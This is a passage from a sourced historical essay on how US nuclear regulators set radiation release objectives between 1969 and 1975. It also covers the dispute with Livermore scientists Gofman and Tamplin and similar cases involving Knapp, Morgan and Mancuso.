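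| February 1970 | Design objectives of 1 to 2 percent for water and 3 to 6 percent for gases | The commissioners approved them, then gave way to Holifield |
| March 1970 | "As low as practicable", with no numbers | The Commission announced it on March 27 |
| June 1971 | Design objectives of about 5 millirem a year | The Commission published them despite Holifield |

The March 1970 rule required license applicants to explain how they would keep releases down, and it required operators to report their releases twice a year. Ramey told a crowded press conference that the rule was not a response to the Commission's critics, but the reporters did not believe him. Minnesota's governor took the change as an admission that the old rules had been unrealistic. Opponents of numerical limits had feared this reaction, and it came even though the Commission had dropped the numbers.

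About a week after Holifield's ultimatum, Gofman told a lunch audience that none of the agency's officials had "a shred of honesty". The regulatory staff had just lost a fight for reductions deeper than the tenfold cut he and Tamplin had first requested. Even the Commission scientists who wrote rebuttals of the two men seem not to have known what the regulatory staff were proposing. Privacy did have an advantage, because the commissioners reversed themselves within four months, which might have been much harder if they had cast the October vote in public. But outsiders saw only a united agency defending its limits, and they had no reason to think that anyone inside agreed with them.

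### Why the numbers passed in 1971

The Commission asked for public comments on the March rule and got eighty. Twenty-five of them, including nineteen from utilities and reactor manufacturers, urged it to add numbers. Westinghouse explained that vague wording would lead to disputes with regulators, more challenges from opponents and slower licensing. The Joint Committee's aides had worried that numerical objectives would become requirements, but many of the companies that had to design the plants still wanted numbers. The Commission put the vague rule into effect in January 1971 and told the staff to define it.

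The staff consulted the industry, environmentalists and Lederberg. According to Walker, Lederberg suggested keeping each member of the public below 10 millirem a year. *Recommendations on Radiation Exposure Policy*, an unsigned draft that appears to be Lederberg's, instead applies the 10 millirem figure to the national average. It adds that the existing limit of 500 millirem at a plant's boundary would already achieve this, because exposure falls rapidly with distance. The Commission could therefore have promised a very low average dose without requiring any changes at the plants.

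In March 1971 the staff went further and proposed that a person at a plant's boundary receive no more than 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the individual limit and about a twentieth of natural background. They also proposed an objective of 100 person-rem a year for the surrounding population. Holifield again threatened to withdraw his support, and several utility executives complained that the Commission had surrendered to Gofman and Tamplin. This time the commissioners raised the population figure to 400 person-rem and kept the rest. Seaborg wrote that the argument was so strong that the Commission "simply must go ahead".

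Two things had changed since the commissioners gave in during February 1970. The industry had asked for numbers, and the Commission had a rival regulator. The argument for tighter limits was not much stronger than it had been a year earlier. Critics were louder, and Walker doubts that the Commission would have defied the Joint Committee without them, but they had already been pressing hard in February 1970. The new regulator was the Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon had created in 1970 and given authority over radiation standards outside the plants' boundaries. Seaborg told its head, William Ruckelshaus, that letting the new agency announce lower levels first would hurt the Commission. Ruckelshaus wanted to go first to establish his own agency's credibility. Their staffs agreed on compromise wording, and the Commission published its proposal in June.

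Some radiation experts thought the Commission was giving way to public pressure. Writing for the NCRP in *Proposed Rule Making*, Taylor (1971) accepted that plants should keep releases low but saw no new evidence for changing the basic standards. He feared that worried members of the public would be alarmed by any dose above 5 millirem. The following February he complained that 5 had become a "rigid, magic number", with 4.99 considered good and 5.01 bad.

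Letters to the Commission, collected in the AEC's *Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1971), suggest that he and Johnson had read the public correctly. Irving Like, a lawyer for opponents of a planned plant on Long Island, wrote within days of the announcement, before he had seen the text. He wanted 5 millirem to be an absolute maximum, with penalties including immediate shutdown. The Interior Department thought the numbers might be too loose, because most plants already expected to release less and might see no reason to improve. Los Angeles's power department wanted 50 millirem. Karl Morgan, who directed radiation protection research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defended the Commission's figures. He calculated that 1,200 large plants, each causing the full 400 person-rem, would give a population of 400 million an average of 1.2 millirem a year. He saw no reason for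 anyone to object to limits that the industry was mostly meeting already.

After some 25 days of hearings, in which Minnesota took part, the successor agency, the NRC, settled the matter in 1975. Its *Opinion of the Commission* set objectives for each reactor of 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases. It defined "practicable" by requiring operators to add further equipment whenever it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it would spare the population within fifty miles. The commissioners admitted that the record gave them no firm basis for the $1,000, which was slightly above the highest published estimate, and called it an interim figure. They also insisted that the new objectives were "not radiation protection standards" and left the 500-millirem limit unchanged. The objectives, in *Appendix I to Part 50*, were still in the federal code in August 2026.

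### Would earlier action have calmed the critics?

Walker thinks revising the rule promptly might have limited the criticism, but he doubts that the version Holifield blocked in 1970 would have pleased the critics any more than the rule that replaced it. Whether an earlier revision would have helped depends on which draft the Commission might have adopted and which critics it hoped to satisfy.

Western's 1968 draft would probably have done little good, because it would have extended the 170-millirem average that Gofman and Tamplin attacked the next year. The best opportunity came in the spring of 1969. A national rule stricter than Tsivoglou's limits would have left Minnesota with little to fight about. It would also have lowered the binding limits for power plants, whereas the 1971 proposal added lower objectives but kept the old limits. Gofman dismissed that proposal because the old numbers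 were "still on the books". He might have said the same in 1969, because the Commission could not repeal the Federal Radiation Council's 170-millirem guide for the whole population.

Some opponents wanted no radioactive releases at all, so putting Tsivoglou's limits in a federal rule would not have satisfied them. When Minnesota adopted the limits in May 1969, about two hundred people were in the room, and many were furious that the state had granted a permit at all. They gave a standing ovation to the one board member who wanted to wait until "all doubts are erased".

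Dean Abrahamson, the University of Minnesota anatomy professor who became a leading critic of the Monticello plant, said he was neither for nor against nuclear reactors but wanted answers before the state went ahead. A strict federal rule in the spring of 1969 would have answered at least one of his questions. Instead the dispute continued, and that autumn he arranged for Tamplin to speak at two public meetings on nuclear power.

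## How Gofman and Tamplin's dissent turned into a break with the Commission

When Tamplin accepted Abrahamson's invitations in the autumn of 1969, he had already fallen out with the Commission over a paper attacking one of the agency's critics. Within a year he had lost nearly all of his research group. Gofman, who took his side, lost his research funding in 1972 and returned to his university.

The two main accounts of the break disagree in places. Walker's history for the NRC rests largely on the agency's files. The other is the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), an interview Gofman gave at seventy-six. He was present at most of the scenes he describes, but he was recalling them twenty-five years later and got at least one number wrong. He remembered settling on 13,000 cancer deaths a year for his Senate testimony, but the text he and Tamplin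 submitted gives 16,000 cases.

### The terms on which Gofman came to Livermore

The Commission started the biomedical program at Livermore in 1963, after new Soviet and American bomb tests revived public worry about fallout. Gofman earned his doctorate under Seaborg at Berkeley, where he helped discover uranium-233, then became a physician and became known for his heart research. According to The Nation's *John Gofman’s Nuclear Courage*, the American College of Cardiology later named him one of the twenty-five leading researchers of the previous quarter-century.

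By his own account, Gofman distrusted the Commission and at first turned the job down. John Foster, the laboratory's director, offered to get him a written promise that he could return full-time to his Berkeley professorship, "no questions asked". Gofman then told Seaborg and other officials that he cared about public health, not the Commission's programs, and would not keep quiet about a danger. He recalled that Seaborg replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

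The first test came within three months. Harold Knapp, a scientist at the Commission's headquarters, had calculated that some people in Utah received about a hundred times as much radioactive iodine from bomb tests as the agency had said was possible. Charles Dunham, then head of the Division of Biology and Medicine, asked Gofman and five others to persuade Knapp not to publish. They checked his work, found it sound and told Dunham so. Knapp published, and Gofman recalled that no disaster followed for the Commission.

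Two years later Gofman told the laboratory's directors that digging a new Panama Canal with hydrogen bombs would be "biological insanity". He heard that some colleagues were calling him "the enemy within", but he kept his post and his budget. If his memory is right, he had twice disagreed with the people who paid him, both times in closed meetings, and suffered little for it.

### 375,000 infant deaths, or 4,000

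Ernest Sternglass, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Pittsburgh, set off the quarrel of 1969. American infant mortality had fallen steadily from 1935 to 1950 and more slowly after that. Sternglass extended the earlier trend to 1966, counted the deaths above it, and announced in October 1968 that fallout had killed 375,000 children. The next year *Esquire* published his article "The Death of All Children", in which he argued against the antiballistic missile system that Congress was debating.

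Few experts believed Sternglass. New drugs, including antibiotics, had helped lower infant mortality in the 1940s, so there was no reason to expect it to keep falling at the same rate indefinitely. The British scientists Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, who usually disagreed with the Commission, extended his trend backward and found that it implied a 100 percent death rate among American infants less than a century earlier. John Storer, Totter's deputy in the Division of Biology and Medicine, remarked that young men's hair had been getting longer about as fast as the use of communications satellites had grown. The physicist Freeman Dyson still thought the question deserved attention, because Sternglass "may be right".

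Tamplin responded to Sternglass at a Livermore seminar in April 1969. He attributed most of the change in death rates to living standards and antibiotics, and concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect of fallout at least a hundredfold. But he still estimated that fallout had caused up to 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. The laboratory printed 750 copies of his paper, and two magazines, *Environment* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, offered to publish it.

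The Commission's biologists welcomed the rebuttal but disliked Tamplin's estimate. John Totter, who had succeeded Dunham, discussed it with Tamplin and Gofman by telephone on August 13. In Walker's account, Totter encouraged them to publish the rebuttal in *Environment* but wanted Tamplin to send his own estimates separately to a refereed technical journal. Gofman instead remembered Totter asking them to move the report from the *Bulletin* to "some more restricted genetics journal". Gofman, who had recommended Totter for the job, told him that he wanted a "whitewash" and could go to hell.

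Totter had scientific reasons for his request. He thought Tamplin had made unwarranted assumptions about why infants die and had overlooked experiments on mice and dogs. Tamplin defended the figures as upper limits, and Totter replied that they were "simply incorrect". It is normal to ask an author to submit a doubtful number to referees, but Totter was content for the other half of the paper to appear in a popular magazine without review. The magazine's readers would have learned that Sternglass's estimate was a hundred times too high, but only specialists would have learned that there might still be thousands of deaths.

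The Commission did not try to stop Tamplin, and the *Bulletin* published his article, including the estimates, in December. By then Gofman had told Seaborg that Totter's request was "humiliating" and that the staff were giving him "pleasing" information.

### From fallout to power plants

Tamplin's estimate raised the question of whether nuclear plants, which also release low levels of radioactivity, could harm health. In September, at the University of Vermont, he challenged Commission officials who had said that any health effects from the plants would be too small to detect. The next month, in Minnesota, he said he viewed the industry's growth "with a great deal of anxiety" and that designers should "approach absolute containment" of radioactivity.

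In their San Francisco paper of October 29, which estimated 17,000 extra cancers a year, Gofman and Tamplin made a milder request. They affirmed their support for nuclear power and asked the government to cut the permitted dose by "at least a factor of ten". Gofman always insisted that the paper was conciliatory, and he told *Mother Earth News* that he and Tamplin had not been trying to campaign against atomic power. The text supports him, but he was less conciliatory with reporters. The *San Francisco Chronicle* quoted him as saying that keeping the existing guidelines was "absolute folly".

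Michael May, who had succeeded Foster as the laboratory's director, told Gofman that the Commission was upset because it had no warning of the talk before reporters began asking about it. According to the Department of Energy interview, Gofman agreed to send later papers on radiation and health to Washington in advance. He asked whether anyone would censor them, and May replied, "Who would stand for that?"

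On November 18 the two men testified before a subcommittee on air and water pollution chaired by Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine. Walker describes the dispute at this stage as sharp but civil, which may be fair to how they spoke about the Commission, but they were already harsh toward individual scientists. In a supplement to their testimony, Gofman and Tamplin praised Robley Evans's "beautiful series of investigations" of people exposed to radium but called his conclusions "totally erroneous". They warned that relying on those conclusions could lead to a public health disaster "unparalleled in the history of mankind". They were right about the statistics, but Evans's data covered a few hundred people and could not justify that warning.

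Muskie thanked Gofman and Tamplin for testimony that "even a layman like myself understands". The Joint Committee asked to see them on the same trip, and the meeting went badly. Holifield asked why they were speaking in public before taking their views to other experts. Gofman answered that the Commission refused to take them seriously. His complaint was premature, since the argument with Totter had been about infant deaths and they had proposed cutting the dose limit only three weeks earlier.

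One witness told Walker's source that Holifield "gave Gofman a hard time" and that Gofman "wasn't all that cowed by it". Gofman remembered Holifield telling them that other people had tried to hurt the program, and then, "We got them, and we'll get you." The exact words depend on his memory. But he had complained to Seaborg at the time about the committee's "veiled and unveiled intimidation", so he did not invent the hostility later.

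In the same letter, Gofman told Seaborg, his old teacher, that the Commission's staff had "dangerously misled" him and urged him to look for some objectivity among them. "Hell, Glenn, I know we need electric power," he wrote. Gofman recalled that when he appealed to Seaborg about the staff's attacks, Seaborg replied that he did not intervene in the departments and that Gofman would have to settle the matter with Totter, whose division Gofman was complaining about.

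### The edited conference paper

Seaborg did protect the two men's right to speak. The commissioners considered requiring scientists at the Commission's laboratories either to publish in scientific journals or to clear their public statements with the Commission first. Seaborg and Larson objected strongly, and the commissioners agreed that it was better for these scientists to be "criticized by their peers rather than restricted by the supporting agency".

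Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, restricted Tamplin anyway. Tamplin was preparing a paper for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Boston. His draft went beyond radiation limits into reactor safety and called for a moratorium on building nuclear plants. Batzel feared people would take the draft for the laboratory's official position and pressed Tamplin to change it. Walker could not tell whether Batzel knew what the commissioners had decided. Batzel could ignore them in any case, because the laboratory was partly independent of the Commission.

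Gofman claimed that Batzel struck out everything except "the prepositions and conjunctions". He also said that Tamplin could give the original paper only as a private citizen, without the laboratory's typists or travel money. At the time, however, Tamplin gave the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* a milder account, saying managers had wanted him "to cool it" or choose other words. Walker calls the line about prepositions an exaggeration and points out that the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful.

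Tamplin's remark at the time is good evidence for Walker's view. The delivered paper is weaker evidence, because Gofman had fought the edits before the meeting and Tamplin may have restored some of what Batzel removed. Gofman said he warned May he would tell the symposium's organizer that Tamplin could not come because Livermore was "a scientific whorehouse", and by the next day he had done so. May stormed out, and by Gofman's count the two men did not talk for about nine months.

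Walker finds Batzel's censorship indefensible, and it also failed to improve the paper. Tamplin wrongly told the Boston meeting that federal regulations assumed a safe threshold and ignored the way some radioactive substances concentrate in the food chain. A referee could have corrected both errors and left his opinion of nuclear power alone.

### The review that became BEIR I

The dissenters got an outside review quickly. Muskie wrote to Robert Finch, the chairman of the Federal Radiation Council, on December 1, less than two weeks after the hearing. Finch replied on January 23, 1970, that the council should undertake "a careful review and evaluation" of what scientists had learned about radiation in the previous decade. On February 12 the Surgeon General, Steinfeld, asked the council's staff to begin. The council then arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to conduct the review,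 which became BEIR I.

Calabrese, a critic of the two men, also credits Gofman's testimony with the committee's creation, though he dates the testimony to early 1970. Finch's letter refers to the hearing of November 18, 1969. Finch made his decision only three months after the San Francisco paper. This was a large achievement for two scientists with no new experiments of their own, and it came before most of the insults and before anybody lost staff.

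The review could have given both sides a reason to wait, but the academy expected it to take two years. Finch had made clear that he did not accept all of Gofman and Tamplin's premises, and one of his aides said the review was not meant to cast doubt on the existing standards. But Tamplin announced that Finch had "overruled" the Commission, and *Nucleonics Week*, which was skeptical of the two men's views, called the planned review a triumph for them.

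### Rebuttals and insults

The Commission had meanwhile begun to criticize the two men in public, as Seaborg preferred. At the Boston meeting it handed out its staff's comments on their work, and the Associated Press sent a summary to newspapers. Totter told the *Los Angeles Times* that Gofman and Tamplin could not raise new questions because they had done no experiments that contributed to radiobiology. Walker sees nothing wrong with the Commission publishing a reply, since the two had chosen to speak in public. But the reply came just after Batzel's edits and seems to have enraged them.

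Totter's argument was also weak. Gofman and Tamplin did rely on other people's data, but so did the bodies that set the limits, and scientists can legitimately disagree about what old data mean. The Commission's staff objected more convincingly to the dose the two men assumed and to their assumption that slow exposure does as much harm as a sudden dose.

Gofman and Tamplin mostly answered their critics with abuse. Gofman told Thompson and Larson that the staff's refutations were "blatantly stupid". When Lauriston Taylor advised Muskie that the two men had presented nothing new, they called his letter "fraudulent, hypocritical, and incompetent". Charles Mays, a University of Utah physicist, disagreed with their analysis, though he had sharply criticized the Commission over fallout. Gofman wrote to tell him "how idiotic you truly must be".

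In early 1970, when Gofman and Tamplin were working past midnight on papers for a Joint Committee hearing, Gofman noticed that colleagues had stopped visiting his office. He said it went from "Grand Central Station to a desert". Two scientists came by in the evenings to say that they agreed with his calculations. When he asked for help, they told him that he was a professor with nothing to worry about, while they could lose their careers. Gofman attributed his colleagues' absence to fear of the Commission. His story is secondhand evidence of that fear, and some who stayed away may have disliked the dispute or thought he was wrong.

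Gofman and Tamplin submitted 178 pages for the hearing. Batzel questioned the request for 250 copies but gave in when Gofman threatened to tell Holifield that the laboratory would not print them. Gofman asked for three hours to testify and got one. Holifield admitted that Gofman's delivery was "very impressive" but said the committee had not had time to study so much material. He said it would call Gofman back, but according to Gofman it never did.

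Most other radiation experts disagreed with the two men on the science. Twenty-nine of them signed a petition to Holifield complaining that "a tiny minority of experts" was alarming the public and that a proper answer would be too long and technical for newspapers. In May 1970 an editorial in Physics Today attributed much of the public's mistrust to scientists who made irresponsible claims, and cited Gofman and Tamplin as the latest example.

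Dyson, in *In defense of Gofman and Tamplin* (Dyson and Knoll, 1970), argued that people who set safety standards should assume the linear model until they have good evidence against it, and he urged readers to study the testimony for themselves. His defense was narrower than the claims the two men were making by then and easier to support, since it did not depend on the Commission's officials being liars. Philip Boffey, writing in *Science*, treated Gofman and Tamplin's case with respect but thought they had damaged it with "verbal overkill that alienates their peers".

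Gofman and Tamplin's harsh language hurt them less outside the profession. They had excellent credentials, and people who already doubted the Commission found them more believable because they were attacking their own employer. Governors, other state officials and groups opposed to particular plants quoted them.

### From a tenfold cut to zero

As Gofman and Tamplin raised their cancer estimate during 1970, they stopped asking for a tenfold cut in the permitted dose and called for it to be zero. They complained that they had tried to present their findings "in a polite, scientific way" and had failed.

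The way Gofman and Tamplin were treated only partly explains the break. Tamplin had already spoken of near-total containment in Minnesota before Batzel changed his paper. Anyone who believes that every dose does some harm and that the polluter has to justify it has no obvious reason to stop at a tenth of the old limit.

Still, the Commission might have been able to meet the original request. Its own regulatory staff wanted cuts at least as deep for power plants, but Gofman and Tamplin heard only the rebuttals. When the Commission finally published its 5-millirem objective in June 1971, Tamplin conceded that it was "a step in the right direction", but Gofman was unmoved.

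### Tamplin's eleven staff

Victor Bond's "fictitious dose" critique drew the laboratory back into the dispute. When the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, printed a version of it, Gofman wrote a letter accusing the forum, the Commission and Bond of "a stupid set of lies". May told him to stop sending "such libelous letters" or leave. May also apologized to the forum and released an earlier letter in which he had told Seaborg that Gofman and Tamplin did not speak for Livermore.

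At about the same time, the Commission's staff wrote a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of "definitive action with respect to Gofman and Tamplin". Removing them would end their status as insiders but would anger Congress and the press and cost the agency credibility with scientists. Seaborg advised against it, saying that it would be "very counterproductive to fire them" and that the only real solution was to answer their accusations in open debate.

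On July 5, 1970, the *Washington Post* reported that the laboratory had transferred eleven of the twelve people on Tamplin's staff. Gofman later put the number at thirteen. Tamplin told the paper that he used to lead a group with a budget of more than $300,000, but that you can't be a group leader "if you don't have a group". Gofman had lost two of his twelve staff, but he did not consider this a reprisal, because other offices had lost as many or more.

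The laboratory and the Commission denied any retaliation. The Commission had cut the budgets of all its national laboratories. Batzel accounted for ten of the eleven people Tamplin had lost. He said that seven had moved by mutual agreement and that the laboratory had reassigned three because their work no longer deserved support. The Commission said the loss of staff hardly affected Tamplin's work on radiation limits because he was using published studies. It also said that neither man seemed "inhibited" in criticizing it.

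Another innocent explanation is that support for Plowshare was falling sharply, and one of Tamplin's main projects had been to estimate the radioactivity released by Plowshare explosions. A wish to punish dissent also does not easily explain why managers took so little from Gofman, who was becoming the more outspoken of the two.

Despite these points, Walker concludes that the cut was retaliatory "in intent and effect", although he could not establish whether the commissioners voted for it or a few officials arranged it informally. Tamplin lost far more than others, and the complaints about the value of his work began only after he started speaking about nuclear power. Walker adds that the Commission barely tried to show why the work had suddenly lost its value. His conclusion deserves to be taken seriously because he also thought Gofman and Tamplin had needlessly frightened the public.

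Gofman later supplied evidence that Walker did not have. In early 1994 he telephoned Seaborg and asked him to apologize publicly with May and Batzel, so that scientists at the government's laboratories would feel freer to speak. Seaborg was willing to consider it, but the other two refused and he would not act alone. In the argument that followed, Seaborg said Gofman should know what the other commissioners had wanted to do to him, and that Seaborg himself had "opted for lesser sanctions". Gofman described the call that December, so his memory of it was fresher than his memory of 1969. If he reported it correctly, Seaborg, as the Commission's chairman, had advised against dismissal and accepted a milder punishment.

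Nobody independent seems to have settled at the time whether the Commission had retaliated against Gofman and Tamplin. The AEC's *The 135th meeting of the Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1970) describes a "methodical" inquiry by two of the agency's own officials, requested by the Joint Committee, that found no evidence of reprisal. Walker describes the Commission's report to Holifield as hastily prepared.

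Muskie questioned the Commission's objectivity and asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) for an independent review (*Muskie Asks AAAS to Review Gofman-Tamplin Controversy*, 1970). The AAAS president was still considering the request in September. Walker follows the dispute to mid-1971 and mentions no finding from such a review.

### How they left

The account of Gofman's departure comes mainly from Gofman himself. He said Batzel told him in 1972 that the Commission had asked the laboratory a year earlier to take away the roughly $250,000 a year he was using to study chromosomes and cancer. The laboratory had refused because its managers thought the work was good, even though they disagreed with him about nuclear power. The Commission was now threatening to cut the laboratory's budget by the same amount, which would mean thirteen other people would lose their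 jobs.

Gofman is unexpectedly kind to Batzel in this version, and he had little reason to invent that part. The Commission's reason for wanting the money back is much less clear. The Commission had planned to review the chromosome studies in September 1970, as part of a wider evaluation of the biomedical division, so it may have had doubts about the program itself.

Gofman did not want others to lose their jobs on his account, so he asked the National Cancer Institute to pay for the work instead. Its director seemed optimistic at first, but some weeks later a deputy wrote that the subject was outside the institute's main interests. Gofman suspected that his reputation had put them off. He closed his program and told Batzel that he had little reason to stay without it, although Batzel said he was welcome to. Over the next several months he moved back to Berkeley, where he was still a professor.

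Gofman later thought he had been wrong not to take the matter to the university's academic senate or its regents, who he believed would have given him a fair hearing. His professorship gave him standing that few people at Livermore had, and Tamplin had no comparable post to return to. Tamplin stayed for a time without most of his group and then left the laboratory, which had become unwelcoming to him, though the date is uncertain.

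BEIR I appeared in the year Gofman lost his program. Its committee rejected Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of the risk per rad. In its summary for the National Academies, the committee expected nuclear power to add less than about 1 millirem a year to the average American's dose, provided that the plants worked as planned, waste was managed safely, and no sabotage or catastrophic accidents occurred. It also judged the 170-millirem guide unnecessarily high, because the country could meet its needs with far lower exposures.

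## Other radiation scientists who lost contracts, papers or posts

Other scientists in the nuclear program, besides Gofman and Tamplin, also said that an employer or funder had tried to silence them. Harold Knapp, the mathematician whose fallout paper Gofman reviewed in 1963, had estimated how much radioactive iodine children swallowed in milk. Karl Morgan of Oak Ridge, who helped found health physics, wrote a paper criticizing the type of reactor the government favored. Thomas Mancuso of the University of Pittsburgh studied deaths among workers at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. In all three cases, the evidence of retaliation is weaker than it is for Tamplin's loss of staff.

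| Scientist | Finding or argument | What the institution did | Its reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapp, 1962–64 | Fallout gave some infants 120 to 440 rads to the thyroid | Safety officials attacked his paper, and a special committee reviewed it | Technical faults, and the likely public reaction | He published in *Nature* |
| Morgan, 1971 | Fast breeder reactors would spread plutonium that could be used in bombs | Managers replaced his conference paper, by his account | The laboratory's funding was at risk | He gave the altered version and left the next year |
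| Mancuso, 1964–77 | Radiation caused more cancer at Hanford than official estimates implied | The Energy Department ended his contract and gave the study to other contractors | He had produced too little to publish | He published elsewhere, and auditors mostly supported the department |

### Knapp and the milk

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and the Commission's staff doubted that something so short-lived could do much harm inside the body. They judged the safety of the Nevada bomb tests by the gamma radiation outdoors. Yet by the early 1950s, scientists at Hanford knew that iodine settles on grass and becomes concentrated in the milk of cows that eat it. It then collects in the thyroid of whoever drinks the milk. The Commission did not check milk for iodine during the tests of the 1950s, so there was no record of how much children near the site had received.

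According to Jessee's dissertation on the history of fallout science, Knapp lacked measurements of iodine in milk from the early 1950s, so he estimated it from gamma radiation. He calculated the ratio between the two from 1962 readings and applied it to the earlier gamma readings. For a one-year-old, the thyroid dose from milk could be 60 to 240 times the external dose from the same fallout. He estimated that an infant who drank a liter of contaminated milk a day for three weeks after a 1953 test called Harry received 120 to 440 rads.

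Together, those ranges imply an external dose of only about 2 rads. The Commission's limit was 3.9 roentgens a quarter, so fallout from a test could stay within that limit and still give a child's thyroid more than 100 rads. A citizens' committee in St. Louis independently estimated 100 to 700 rads for infants in the same part of Utah.

On September 13, 1962, Knapp sent Charles L. Dunham a memorandum with an early report on radioiodine, marked for official use only. The paper that caused the fight is dated June 1, 1963. Two weeks later Gordon Dunning, the deputy director of operational safety, criticized it in an 18-page memorandum. His superior, Woodruff, at first sent Dunham only the technical comments (*Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*, 1963). Three days later Woodruff sent the whole memorandum and endorsed all of it.

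Jessee thinks Dunning was most worried about the public. Dunning quoted a colleague who said the Commission had told the world for years that its operations were safe, and now this might not be so. He asked what the press would say if a staff member could say that. Knapp replied that it looked "mightily silly" to start doubting the theory only when it gave an unwelcome answer.

Knapp had left the Commission by the time he replied. He wrote his reply (Knapp 1963) on the letterhead of the Institute for Defense Analyses, at the Pentagon, and did not explain the move. He may have left because of the quarrel, but the Pentagon job suggests he was not shut out of government work. He sent copies to the special review committee, which Wright Langham chaired. Its four other members included Gofman, who later remembered six reviewers. Knapp published a version of the reply in *Nature* in 1964.

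The Commission's officials delayed Knapp's finding and argued about it partly for bad reasons, but they sent it to competent reviewers and did not stop him from publishing. Later researchers have confirmed his main point, that gamma readings were a poor guide to the total dose. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published iodine dose estimates for every county in the country. Jessee used the institute's calculator for a boy born in Montana in July 1950 who drank one to three glasses of milk a day, and got a range of 10 to 190 rads. According to *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*, an advocacy group's summary of a congressional investigation, the institute's researchers had "substantially delayed" the report.

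### Morgan's conference paper

In 1971 Morgan still defended the Commission's 5-millirem objective, but he worried about the liquid metal fast breeder, a reactor that would run on plutonium and produce more of it. He expected tons of plutonium to travel through big cities and thought terrorists could separate enough to make a crude bomb. He preferred the molten salt breeder, which Oak Ridge had developed and which used uranium-233.

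Morgan told the story in his memoir, *The Angry Genie*, and Nuclear Green's *K.Z. Morgan Angry Genie of ORNL* (2008) quotes a review of the book at length. Morgan planned to compare the two reactors at an international meeting in July 1971 and sent 250 copies of his paper ahead. While he was on vacation, someone at the laboratory decided to destroy the copies and substitute a revised version. Managers told him that the president was adding $30 million for a demonstration fast breeder and that Morgan was "jeopardizing the welfare of the laboratory". They implied that hundreds of jobs depended on his silence. He gave the talk without mentioning either reactor and later called this the biggest mistake of his life.

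The main evidence is Morgan's memory. He wrote the book with a trial lawyer after years of testifying against the nuclear industry. Nuclear Green describes him as having "very large axes to grind" and advises caution. The threat is still believable, because Oak Ridge cut its staff from 5,500 to 3,800 during those years and its managers had good reason to fear offending their main funder. They also had no obvious scientific reason to remove praise for their own laboratory's reactor, so if Morgan's account is accurate, they were protecting their budget.

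His departure from Oak Ridge in 1972 is a separate matter. *Karl Morgan*, by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, claims that he resigned when his superiors ordered him to suppress information about the toxicity of plutonium. The memoir says he did describe the dangers of plutonium but left out the reactors. He was 64 that year and had earned a pension, so an ordinary retirement is at least as likely. In the Department of Energy interview *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D*, he complained that Oak Ridge never offered him "as much as a dollar a year" to come back, as it did other retirees. After leaving, he taught as a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology for eleven years.

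Even if Morgan was censored, not all of his claims about reactors were sound. He suggested that if he had stood his ground, the world might never have had reactors like those at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, but neither of those was a breeder reactor.

### Mancuso and the Hanford workers

The Commission hired the University of Pittsburgh in 1964 to study the health of workers at several government nuclear plants, with Mancuso in charge. He did not collect the Hanford data himself. The Hanford Environmental Health Foundation (1978), which provided Hanford's medical services under a federal contract, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the foundation had gathered the data since the study began.

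In 1974 Samuel Milham, a researcher for Washington State, reported an excess of cancer among Hanford workers. Mancuso's preliminary results did not yet show one. His contract ended in 1977. He said that officials had wanted him to announce those results to refute Milham, and that he lost the contract because he refused. The Energy Department, which had inherited the study by the time the dispute reached Congress, said that he was not producing publishable conclusions.

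Mancuso's supporters give different accounts of why he lost his contract. Cold War Patriots' *Dr. Thomas Mancuso, an American hero* says he published evidence of harm in 1977 and lost his contract afterward. It also says officials suppressed a contractor's reassessment that had agreed with Milham, a serious charge that needs better support than an advocacy group's account. *The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers*, which relies on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, argues that officials funded a study they thought badly designed because they wanted to reassure workers, then transferred control of it to the employer when it looked as though it might find more cancer. That charge is more damaging than Mancuso's own because it implies that the government tolerated poor work while it was convenient.

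A House subcommittee held hearings on radiation and health in 1978, and the Energy Department's inspector general reported on the case that May. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, then reviewed both the decision and the inspector general's report. GAO's *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979) found that officials had long been unhappy with Mancuso and had seriously considered replacing him years before anybody knew of Milham's findings. The auditors criticized the department for not acting sooner and thought the inspector general's report appeared fair.

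This is the best independent evidence in the case, and it weakens the claim that the department invented its complaints after 1974. It does not completely rule out retaliation, because an agency can tolerate slow work for years and lose patience only when the results become inconvenient. The auditors also saw an "image problem" in giving the study to three of the department's existing contractors, because the department would be using the same contractors to promote nuclear power and to study whether it was safe.

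Mancuso went on working with Alice Stewart, a British physician and epidemiologist, and George Kneale, a statistician. In a 1977 paper in *Health Physics*, they compared the recorded doses of Hanford workers who had died of cancer with those of workers who had died of other causes. The workers who had died of cancer tended to have higher doses, and the three concluded that official estimates of the risk were too low.

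Critics objected that the comparison left out everybody who was still alive. Suppose there are two groups of a thousand workers, one with high doses and one with low doses, and each group has 20 cancer deaths. If the high-dose group has 60 deaths from other causes and the low-dose group has 80, then half of the people who died of cancer had high doses, compared with 43 percent of the people who died of something else. Cancer would seem linked to radiation even though both groups had the same number of cancer deaths. This could easily happen at a nuclear plant, because people who are healthy enough to keep working tend to accumulate larger doses.

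The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for outside opinions on the paper by Mancuso, Stewart and Kneale. Land (1978), a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, reviewed it, and the agency paid three researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine to reanalyze the data. The reanalysis became Blum, Johnson and Mulvihill's *A Critical Evaluation of the Mancuso, Stewart, and Kneale Report* (1979). Gilbert (1984), who had analyzed the Hanford records at Pacific Northwest Laboratory since 1975, reviewed the study's limitations and its "controversial conclusions" in *The Hanford Study*.

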